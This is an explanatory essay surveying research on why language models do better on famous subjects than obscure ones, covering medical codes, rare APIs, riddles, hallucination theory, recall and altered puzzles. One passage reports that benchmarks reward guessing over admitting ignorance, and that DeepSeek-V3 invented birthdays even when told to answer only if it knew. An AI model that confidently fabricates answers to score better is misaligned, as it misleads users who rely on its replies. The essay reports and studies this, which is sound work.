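Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* that frequency had almost no effect. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge summaries with the medical terms marked, and asked for each term's number in SNOMED CT, an international catalogue that gives every medical concept a long identifying number. Between 14% and 19% of the numbers the models wrote did not exist in the catalogue's current US edition.

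Born and colleagues used a program to count how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries. This count had almost no correlation with the rate of non-existent codes (−0.04, where 0 means no correlation and −1 means that errors fall in perfect step with frequency). Many of the terms with the highest rates were routine, including MCV, MCH and RDW, abbreviations for red blood cell measurements that appear on ordinary blood test reports.

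The most likely reason is that the code for a common concept can be rarely written down. Doctors often write "MCV" in their notes but rarely include its SNOMED number. A model can therefore interpret the abbreviation correctly even if the number appeared only a few times in its training text. Similarly, a chatbot could answer many questions about a famous company and still be unable to give its tax registration number. How often a term appears in hospital notes is a poor proxy for popularity here, because it doesn't measure how often the required answer appears in training text.

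The form of the errors supports this explanation. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, calculated from the other digits to catch typing mistakes. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit, as expected if the models were producing plausible strings of digits. When Born and colleagues gave the models a short list of candidate codes for each term, non-existent codes almost disappeared, but the models still often failed to give the right one.

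The hallucination measure also leaves out most mistakes, because a real code for the wrong disease does not count as a hallucination. The models gave the correct code for only 30% to 45% of the marked terms, so real but wrong codes were more common than non-existent ones. The correlation does not show whether the models chose the right code as often for rare concepts as for common ones.

Born and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which may also hide a link between frequency and errors. It looks for a straight-line relationship, and a few very common concepts can dominate it. If errors fell only with each tenfold increase in frequency, the result could still be close to zero. They found slightly more non-existent codes for narrow concepts than for broad ones (correlation 0.09), and suggest that broad concepts' codes are more common in training data.

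Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing coding system, and that system helped label their test data. This is a reason to be careful with their comparison between products, but it matters less for the correlation, which depends on whether a code exists.

### Programming and data analysis

In programming, the famous cases are tools that appear often in public code. Programs use other people's software through interfaces called APIs, each with its own command names and required inputs. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, which tests models on APIs for cloud computing services and records how often each API appears publicly. GPT-4o wrote a valid command for only about 39% of the rarely used APIs.

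Giving GPT-4o the documentation raised this to about 48%. With a poor search tool, however, extra documentation lowered accuracy on common APIs by up to 39 percentage points. A programmer who tests an assistant on a popular library could therefore misjudge both the value of documentation and the assistant's accuracy on rare libraries.

Data analysis also has famous examples, such as the Iris table of flower measurements, which many courses use as a first exercise. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce many popular datasets word for word. They then gave the models example rows and asked them to predict a missing value in another row. The models predicted better on datasets they had seen in training than on ones released after training, although they still did reasonably well on the new ones.

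In data analysis, performance is overstated more because of memorization than because of missing knowledge. Someone who uploads the Iris dataset to see whether a chatbot can analyse data may be testing whether it remembers the dataset. Their firm's own sales figures, which were never on the web, would be a better test.

Both studies date from 2024, before the coding agents that programmers use now, which can look up documentation, run a program and correct it after an error message. An invented command often causes an error, so an agent has a chance to notice it. This gives programming an advantage over law, where a false citation looks the same as a real one until somebody looks it up. Agents may still do worse on rare libraries than on popular ones, but we can't tell from these results.

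### Images and names in five languages

*Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) studies entity linking. The model receives a picture and a passage in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese, with one name marked, and has to give the title of the matching English Wikipedia article. For example, a Japanese text mentions only a "cruise ship", but the photo shows *Diamond Princess* painted on the hull.

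The best earlier model, Cultural Pangea, scored 81.1% on the whole test. Pengpun and colleagues measured rarity in 15 ways and looked at the rarest 5% of subjects under each. Five of the 15 show the range:

| Meaning of "rarest 5%" | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest Wikipedia categories | 41% | 40 |
| Fewest page views | 43% | 38 |
| Fewest statements in Wikidata | 44% | 37 |
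| Fewest incoming links in Wikidata | 58% | 24 |
| Lowest age | 66% | 15 |

Accuracy fell for rare subjects under every definition of rarity, even though the definitions often pick out different subjects. On average, the rare groups from two definitions had only 37% of their members in common. Page views alone would miss many subjects that are hard for the model because there is little structured information about them. India's withdrawal of large banknotes in 2016, for example, has a rich Wikipedia article but a sparse Wikidata entry.

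The fall is more striking because Cultural Pangea had been trained on culturally specific material. The test also leaves out the most obscure subjects, because every correct answer is the title of an English Wikipedia article. And the model had a passage and a picture to work from, which is more help than a closed-book question about a name provides.

### Riddles from 62 communities

For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 167 people to write 6,191 new riddles about their own cultures, in their own languages. Unlike the cowboy riddle, these were not on the web with their answers, so a model had to work them out. Native speakers scored more than half of the replies, and simple rules and two AI judges scored most of the rest.

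About a third of the riddles had a very rare word in the English version of the answer. The odds of a correct reply to these were 0.54 times the odds for riddles with common answers. If a model solved 60% of the riddles with common answers, that ratio would put it at about 45% on those with rare words.

One riddle from Goa asks for a layered sweet that people make at Christmas. The answer is *bebinca*, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets that includes it. Nguyen and colleagues measured rarity by how often a word appears in English, so a word like *bebinca* can count as rare even if everyone in Goa knows it. Rare words also account for little of the difficulty, since all the riddle features the study measured together explained only 3% of the variation between individual riddles.

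The amount of text available in a language had a larger effect. Average accuracy across all models was 37% for languages with more than ten million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 13% for those with fewer than 10,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, solved 79% of the riddles overall, but no model solved more than 22% of those in Lumasaba, from Uganda, or Mongondow, from Indonesia. On American riddles in English, even the median model scored 73%. An American who tries a chatbot on questions about American life is therefore testing it where it is strongest.

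Language is only part of the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues translated riddles from five of the hardest communities into English, five models' accuracy rose from 22% to 32%. The same models scored about 69% on communities with high-resource languages, so translation closed only about a fifth of the gap.

Some of the remaining gap may exist because some writers' riddles were harder than others'. Most communities had only one or two writers, and nearly half of the writers who answered a survey had tried their riddles on AI tools to adjust the difficulty. Differences between writers could help explain why models averaged 46% on Chinese riddles from Singapore but only 28% on those from China, even though China is a well-known country.

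### Where the evidence is strongest

The most convincing results come from Supreme Court cases and entity linking, because the task stays the same while the subject becomes less familiar. The comparisons between disorders, cities and communities show the same pattern, but other factors vary along with fame, such as how a state organises its laws or who wrote the riddles. I would rely on these comparisons for the direction of the effect but not its size.

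The medical codes suggest a limit to the pattern. Performance seems to depend on how often the required answer appears together with the subject in training text, and a famous subject can have an obscure answer. The largest gaps in the evidence are in tasks many people now give to AI systems: writing code with rare libraries, analysing private data, and finding ordinary court cases with a current model.

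## Why do models handle famous subjects better?

Famous subjects appear often in training text, and each mention gives a model another chance to learn the same facts. When researchers deleted the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions and trained a model without them, its accuracy fell on the questions that had been well documented. Repetition also seems to make a stored fact easier to recall. The strongest models in a 2026 study had stored nearly all the obscure Wikipedia facts tested, but they often failed to recall them.

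When a model can't produce a fact, it may decline to answer or make something up. Which it does seems to depend partly on whether it treats the name in the question as familiar.

### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured repetition directly instead of estimating it from popularity. They worked with models whose training text is public and, for each question in two large question sets, counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

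The largest model they tested this way was BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. It correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On average over that range, each tenfold increase in documents raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Counts of relevant documents are noisy. Kandpal and colleagues read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful. If ten documents are counted as relevant, only three or four may state the fact.

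Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject no longer predicted accuracy. The same was probably true of the medical codes, because doctors rarely write them next to even the most common terms.

To check whether obscure questions are simply harder, whatever the training text contains, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered the same kind of question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, so the obscure questions were not harder to understand. This comparison doesn't show how many of the answers people would have known without the Wikipedia text.

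### Deleting the documents and training again

The correlation between the number of relevant documents and accuracy could have another cause, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large public collection of web pages. They then sorted trivia questions into groups by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and picked 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest.

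Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, and the deletion made little difference. The second model did much worse than the first on questions with many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents themselves produce the accuracy.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the second model trained on less text and for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse at everything. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents had been deleted. Results for questions whose documents were kept would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. Second, they deleted all the relevant documents for each question rather than only some, so the experiment can't show how much each extra mention helps.

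One mention of a fact may not be enough for a model to learn it. In their survey of the research, Badhe and colleagues write that a rare fact adjusts a model's parameters only a few times, and later training on other text can overwrite those adjustments. A model can also easily reduce its prediction errors by learning a generic guess. In their example, it may learn to predict that a person born in 18th-century France was a peasant, which is often right and requires no knowledge of the person.

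Collecting text from more places may not help models much with obscure subjects. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public collections and found that ranking questions by their number of relevant documents gave a similar order in each (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order). A company that one collection barely mentions is likely to be rare in the others too.

### How often must a model be wrong about birthdays?

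In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that a *base model*, the text predictor before its further training as an assistant, has a minimum error rate.

Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) gives the publication date of Stephen King's *The Shining* as an example. A model must have read that the novel came out in 1977, but it can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen those numbers together. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors on unfamiliar arithmetic.

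Suppose a model trains on 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are about someone who comes up only once. The share of one-off items in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new, a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of further questions of the same kind will be about people who were not in the training text. Because birthdays are arbitrary, the model can only guess theirs, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

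A model could memorize all 20 million birthdays that appear only once and still face the same minimum, because the people who appear once are used only to estimate how many others are missing. The minimum therefore doesn't imply that models forget whatever they see once.

The full result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m

Here s is the share of training examples about people who appear only once, W is the number of wrong answers available, N is the number of training examples and m is the model's *miscalibration*, explained below. With s = 0.20, W = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms are 0.005 and 0.015, so the minimum error rate is about 18%, less any miscalibration. With one million training examples, the minimum would be about 8%, because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate.

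Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s. In the birthday example, the best such model would be wrong between 18% and 20% of the time, so the minimum is a close estimate of its error rate.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes error-free training text, a single way to write each fact, and users who ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where these assumptions fail. For example, errors should be more common if obscure people make up a larger share of users' questions than of mentions on the web.

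Facts sometimes do follow a pattern, and models can then guess better than the theorem assumes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, treated every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues object that in science some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. In their experiments on materials and DNA, models trained on more facts that appeared only once made more correct predictions about things they had never seen. A model may be able to make an informed guess about an unfamiliar alloy, but not about a stranger's birthday or most of what the purchasing manager's colleagues want to know about a valve maker.

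Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier theorem experimentally. They trained very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models' miscalibration also rose, which allowed the error rate to stay well below the share of once-seen facts.

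These models are far cruder than a chatbot, and many of their errors probably came from combining parts of two films. But Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies and found an effect in the same direction. When they trained the models again on as little as 5% of the examples, false statements fell by up to 40%.

### Why "I don't know" avoids the minimum

The theorem's miscalibration term accounts for a model that makes no errors because it answers every question with "I don't know". The term covers all replies to which the model assigns a probability greater than one in W. Miscalibration is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to these replies and their total frequency in text like the training data.

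Training a model to predict text pushes this difference towards zero. Suppose the training text always supplies a birthday, but the model answers "I don't know" for everyone it hasn't seen, who make up 20% of cases. In those cases it assigns full probability to an answer that never appears in the text, so its miscalibration is 0.20 and the minimum error rate falls to zero. This makes the model worse at predicting text but more reliable as an assistant.

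Further training can therefore remove these errors in principle, but developers have reasons to train assistants to guess instead. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

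Models can guess even when told not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It would presumably have given Einstein's birthday correctly, so a tester who asked only about famous people would miss this behaviour.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Both accounts attribute errors on obscure subjects to what the model failed to learn. Calderon and colleagues found that this explanation no longer fits the strongest models well, at least for facts on Wikipedia. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages, measuring encoding and recall separately.

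For encoding, the model saw the opening of the Wikipedia page, cut off just before the fact, and passed if it could complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. For recall, it had to pass four short questions without seeing that text, two in the order of the original sentence and two in reverse. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

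Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. These are the results for Google's Gemini-3-Pro. The last row shows the gains they report from "thinking", the intermediate text a model writes before it answers.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
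| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 |
| Encoded facts recalled with or without thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model had stored and could recall directly, about 84% for popular pages and 60% for obscure ones. If the model had stored the obscure facts as often as the popular ones, the obscure share would have been only 63%. So about three points of the 24-point gap come from missing facts, and the rest from failures of recall.

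The recall test is stricter than the encoding test. A model needs four passes out of four for recall but only one out of two for encoding, which makes recall look worse for every kind of fact. The opening of a Wikipedia page, typically about 100 words, may also contain hints that let a model work out an answer it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out facts that a reader could guess, but some of the 94.5% may still be good guesses.

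Other evidence also suggests that models can recognize facts they fail to recall. In Zhong and colleagues' recognition test, GPT-4o could often pick out an obscure paper's authors even when it couldn't name them. Calderon and colleagues found that the order of a question affected recall much more than recognition. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for most models, so the link between the two names was available in both directions.

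This probably matters more for obscure subjects. People write about a famous company from many angles, including its owner, products and rivals. The Slovenian packaging company may appear in only one sentence, which begins with its name, so a question that starts from the owner would be unlike anything in the training text. Calderon and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for much of what they found.

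### What thinking recovered

Thinking helped most with the facts that were hardest to recall. It added 20 points for Gemini-3-Pro on the least viewed pages and 11 on the most viewed, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. It also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine points to two.

Thinking seems to help with facts that require no reasoning mainly by helping models recall what they have stored. In models built for thinking, it recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those that they hadn't stored. If the models were mainly working answers out from related facts, thinking should also help with facts that they hadn't stored. Thinking might also make replies more varied, so that a correct one turns up by luck, but Calderon and colleagues rule this out as the main reason because these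 models became more consistently correct over the eight replies.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. A model asked where a band first played may write down what it can recall about the band's early years, and those details bring it closer to the wording of the text it learned from. A model can work out a fact it hasn't stored only in some cases, because it may also lack the related facts it would need.

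### Were the older studies wrong about missing facts?

Kandpal and colleagues' models probably lacked many of the obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in small recent models. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Larger models lack fewer facts, so failures of recall make up more of their errors.

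The older study's forecast looks less reliable. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in BLOOM's results and estimated that it would need more than a quintillion parameters, several million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They assumed a larger version of the same model and didn't allow for changes in training or for thinking before answering.

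However, Calderon and colleagues' "obscure" facts are not very obscure. They all come from Wikipedia pages, which developers probably take care to include in their training text. The packaging company has no such page, so a model may well not have stored its owner's name, and in that case more thinking won't recover it. The finding that strong models store almost everything therefore applies to moderately famous subjects, which are better known than most of the firms on the manager's list.

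### How a model "recognises" a name

A careful assistant would say when it lacks a fact or can't recall it, and researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model does. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified patterns in a model's internal activity that distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, they could make the model refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent details about unknown ones.

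They found the patterns in a base model, but the same patterns also affected refusals in the assistant built from it. This suggests that assistant training uses a signal already present in the base model. It also fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that a model's internal activity indicates how well known a paper is before the model names any authors.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a more detailed account of what determines whether the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. By default, one group of internal signals is active for any question and pushes the model to reply that it lacks information. If the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses this default and the model answers. When the question is about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the default stays active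 and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signal by hand, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

The signal responds to the name, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to the question. In one case the researchers traced, someone asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave the title of a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. The "known" signals were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer.

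A half-familiar name can lead a model to make a confident error. The name is common enough to suppress the model's default refusal, but the model hasn't learned the particular fact or can't retrieve it. It then gives the most plausible answer, which for a question about a researcher's work is a well-known paper on the right topic.

The evidence for this mechanism comes from a small number of examples in a model from 2024. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools themselves. If half-familiar names were the main source of errors, wrong answers should peak at middling levels of fame, but GPT-4's showed no such peak in Sun and colleagues' comparison of head, torso and tail. The three groups may be too broad to reveal one. So far, the mechanism explains how particular errors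 arise, but not how common they are.

### Asking about things that don't exist

Invented names can test the default refusal on a large scale, because any answer that assumes the thing exists must be wrong. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 invented concepts from parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion words and word fragments. They asked 21 models about these concepts and counted every reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

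Much depended on the wording. "Does this term exist?" leaves the matter open, while "What does this term mean?" takes it for granted. The table gives hallucination rates for invented technical terms:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 51% |
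| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always answered correctly when asked whether an invented term existed, but when asked what the same terms meant, it explained more than a third of them as if they were real. With invented events and works, it made this mistake about 29% of the time for both questions. The larger Llama model explained invented terms about twice as often as the smaller one, so a model that can recall more facts is not necessarily better at detecting when it has none about a subject.

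Some of these "hallucinations" are mild. A model that describes the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival as a short film festival in Melbourne has only restated the name, but it would still count as failing to abstain. Low hallucination rates can also mislead, because the models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts that appeared no more than 15 times in the same collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts rose and fell together (correlation 0.755). The link with common concepts was much weaker (0.322). Models seem to treat rare real concepts much like invented ones. Unlike invented concepts, however, rare ones have true answers, and abstention rates don't measure how often models get them right.

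These results suggest an easy addition to a spot check. The manager could make up a valve manufacturer with a plausible name and ask when its safety certificate expires. She should word the question as her colleagues would, since they won't begin by asking whether the company exists. An invented date would be a clear warning. A refusal would be less informative, because a real supplier's half-familiar name might still override the model's default of declining to answer.

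## Does solving a famous puzzle show that a model can solve similar ones?

Solving a famous puzzle is weak evidence that a model can solve similar ones. In a 2026 test, nine models solved 85% of popular riddles but 51% of versions with the trick removed, which people found easier than the originals. These altered versions exaggerate the weakness somewhat, because their resemblance to the originals misleads models that can solve the same problem when it is worded differently. Most of the evidence also comes from models that answered without thinking first, or from thinking models released by mid-2025.

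### How an altered variant works

In the altered version of the purchasing manager's riddle, the cowboy leaves on Monday instead of Friday, so counting three days forward is enough. The two versions share nearly all their words, but the remembered answer, that Friday is the horse, fits only the original. The Monday version should be easier for someone who works out the answer but may be harder for someone who relies on memory.

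In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early study of altered puzzles, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school maths problems and added irrelevant details. Both changes lowered the scores of common models, according to a summary in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025).

Changing only the numbers in a puzzle soon seemed to cause models less trouble. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) told the people writing the test in *Recitation over Reasoning* not to simply change the numbers, because models coped well with that. Each variant had to require a completely different solution.

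### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Nine models answered each of the resulting 60 questions ten times, giving 5,400 responses. The researchers also gave six questions each to 100 people recruited through Princeton University, and excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew.

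| | Original riddles solved | Variants solved | Riddles reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74% | 51% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |
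| **All nine models** | **84.9%** | **50.7%** | |
| **People** | **50.5%** | **80.5%** | |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the original riddles and worst on the variants, in which a detail had been changed. A tester who chose a model by its score on the famous riddles would have picked the one most likely to fail on the variants. About 91% of the models' errors on the variants came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

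The last column comes from a memorization test. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. Models that reproduced more riddles also tended to solve more. Stronger models may simply be better at both, so the researchers also looked at individual riddles.

The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the variant. An increase of one standard deviation in the similarity score multiplied the odds of solving the riddle by 1.43 and the odds of solving the variant by 0.76. For a model that would otherwise solve 80% of the riddles and 50% of the variants, that increase would raise the first figure to about 85% and lower the second to about 43%. Memorized riddles simply being easier would not explain why models did worse on their variants.

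However, a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't necessarily repeat the remembered answer when given a variant. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its accuracy dropped by only ten points on the variants, the smallest drop among the nine models.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no response used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore don't show what the same models could do with more time to work. However, the researchers explicitly turned thinking off only for Qwen and ran the other models on default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's default settings included some thinking, that could explain part of its lead.

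The scoring was lenient. In the version of the cowboy riddle that the researchers used, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. A model could get credit for answering that the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, because this is logically possible. With stricter scoring, the gap between riddles and variants was wider.

### Classic logic puzzles with a changed detail

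Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, the solver must measure out four litres with jugs of other sizes. In the variant, one jug already contains four litres, so no pouring is needed.

The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, solved only 60% of the variants. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54% and GPT-4o solved 30%. The five open models, most of them small, solved between 22% and 50%.

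Better instructions helped a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted models to read the problem twice, work in steps, check the result, and avoid using memorized solutions or making assumptions about missing information. This raised the open models' scores by 5 to 10 percentage points and the other models' scores by about 10. The best open model still solved only 56%.

Failing some of the variants is poor evidence of memorization. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The familiar solution is that the river is frozen, but the expected answer here is that the dog is bald. The variant replaces one trick with another, so a model could get it wrong without relying on memory.

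Another variant has three ants on the corners of a triangle that "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and asks for the probability that two of them collide. The intended answer is zero, since they all go the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered 75%, which is correct for the familiar puzzle, where each ant picks a direction at random. But the variant's wording reads like a mistake, and one reply explicitly reinterpreted it as "randomly pick a direction", as a person might reasonably have done.

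### Are the variants just trick questions?

Variants of famous puzzles may mislead a model in ways that ordinary problems would not. The question "How is this possible?" suggests that something odd is happening, even if a cowboy only stayed from Sunday to Monday. A model may also assume that the user mistyped the famous puzzle and quietly correct it, which is often helpful when the user did make a mistake.

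Yan and colleagues tested the mistyping explanation with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one pair, two cars set out from different cities and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the variant, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. On average, models scored 52 points lower on the variants than on the originals. When the researchers told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and to take them literally, the variant scores were still 47 points below the original ones.

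The assumption that the puzzles contained typing errors therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The instruction helped some models more than others, raising o1 from 30% to 41% but DeepSeek-R1 only from 23% to 26%. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve, so the 52-point gap is probably larger than it would be for an unselected set of puzzles. About a fifth of the variants also had no solution, and models may be especially unlikely to report this.

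Malek and colleagues tested whether resemblance to a famous puzzle causes the errors. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. For example, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, two colours must both reach zero, which makes their difference zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of three. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle is easy, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

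For 64 of the simplified puzzles, the researchers also made a version with the same logic but a different story. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. These versions are just as easy, but they no longer look like the famous puzzles.

| Problems solved, out of 64 | Famous puzzle | Simplified variant | Simplified variant in a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
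| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Average of all nine models tested | 68% | 52% | 62% |

All nine models did better when the easy problem came with a new story. Their scores rose by about 11 points on average, which is a rough estimate of how much the resemblance to the famous puzzle had lowered them. The objection is therefore partly right, because an altered variant understates how well a model handles a simple new problem.

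But the famous puzzles still made the models look more capable than they were. On average, the models solved fewer of the easy problems set in new stories than of the much harder famous puzzles.

Human readers also found irrelevant material from the original puzzle or its solution in 38 of o1's answers to the full set of 97 simplified puzzles. Of those 38 answers, 22 were wrong and followed the original solution almost exactly. On the chameleon variant, o1 correctly said that all the chameleons could end up the same color, but it used the algebra from the original puzzle and never mentioned that the purple and yellow ones could pair up.

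A wrong answer doesn't always show which kind of prior knowledge misled the model. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed clues from 53 puzzles about unfamiliar languages and found that the models gave some answers they could not have derived from the remaining clues. The models may have memorized the published solutions or guessed from better-known languages.

Variants matter most when a user's problem closely resembles a famous one. Suppose a supplier sends the manager a standard contract with one clause reversed. If the chatbot summarises the usual clause instead of the reversed one, it makes the same kind of error as a model that answers "the horse is named Friday". None of these studies tested contracts, so they don't show how often chatbots make this error with them.

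### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

No published study seems to have repeated the riddle test on late-2026 models with thinking switched on. Earlier results for thinking models are mixed. Across all 97 puzzles in Malek and colleagues' test, GPT-4o fell from 75% on the famous puzzles to 20% on the simplified ones, while o3, a thinking model, fell only from 88% to 74%. But in Yan and colleagues' test, thinking models did no better on the variants than models that answered directly.

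*Phantom Recall* doesn't settle the question either. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present o3's 30-point lead over GPT-4o as a comparison of thinking and non-thinking models, but o3 is a different model from GPT-4o and may be better for other reasons.

Newly written puzzles are a better guide to performance on ordinary new problems, because a model can't have memorized their answers or confuse them with a famous original. In *The Token Games* (2026), where models compete by setting puzzles for each other, GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the puzzles it received and GPT-4o solved 21%. So strong recent models can solve many puzzles they haven't memorized.

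Hobbyists' puzzles are harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 riddles, ciphers and other problems from a public puzzle site. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66%. Few of these puzzles are as famous as the cowboy riddle, but most had been online with their answers for years, so models could have seen them in training. Only 56 were newer than the training data of six of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and the percentages above combine old and new puzzles.

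### Strawberries and pelicans

Some questions become famous because AI systems fail them. Many chatbots once miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", and people still use the word as a quick test. The task is harder for a model than it looks because models process text in fragments that usually contain several letters.

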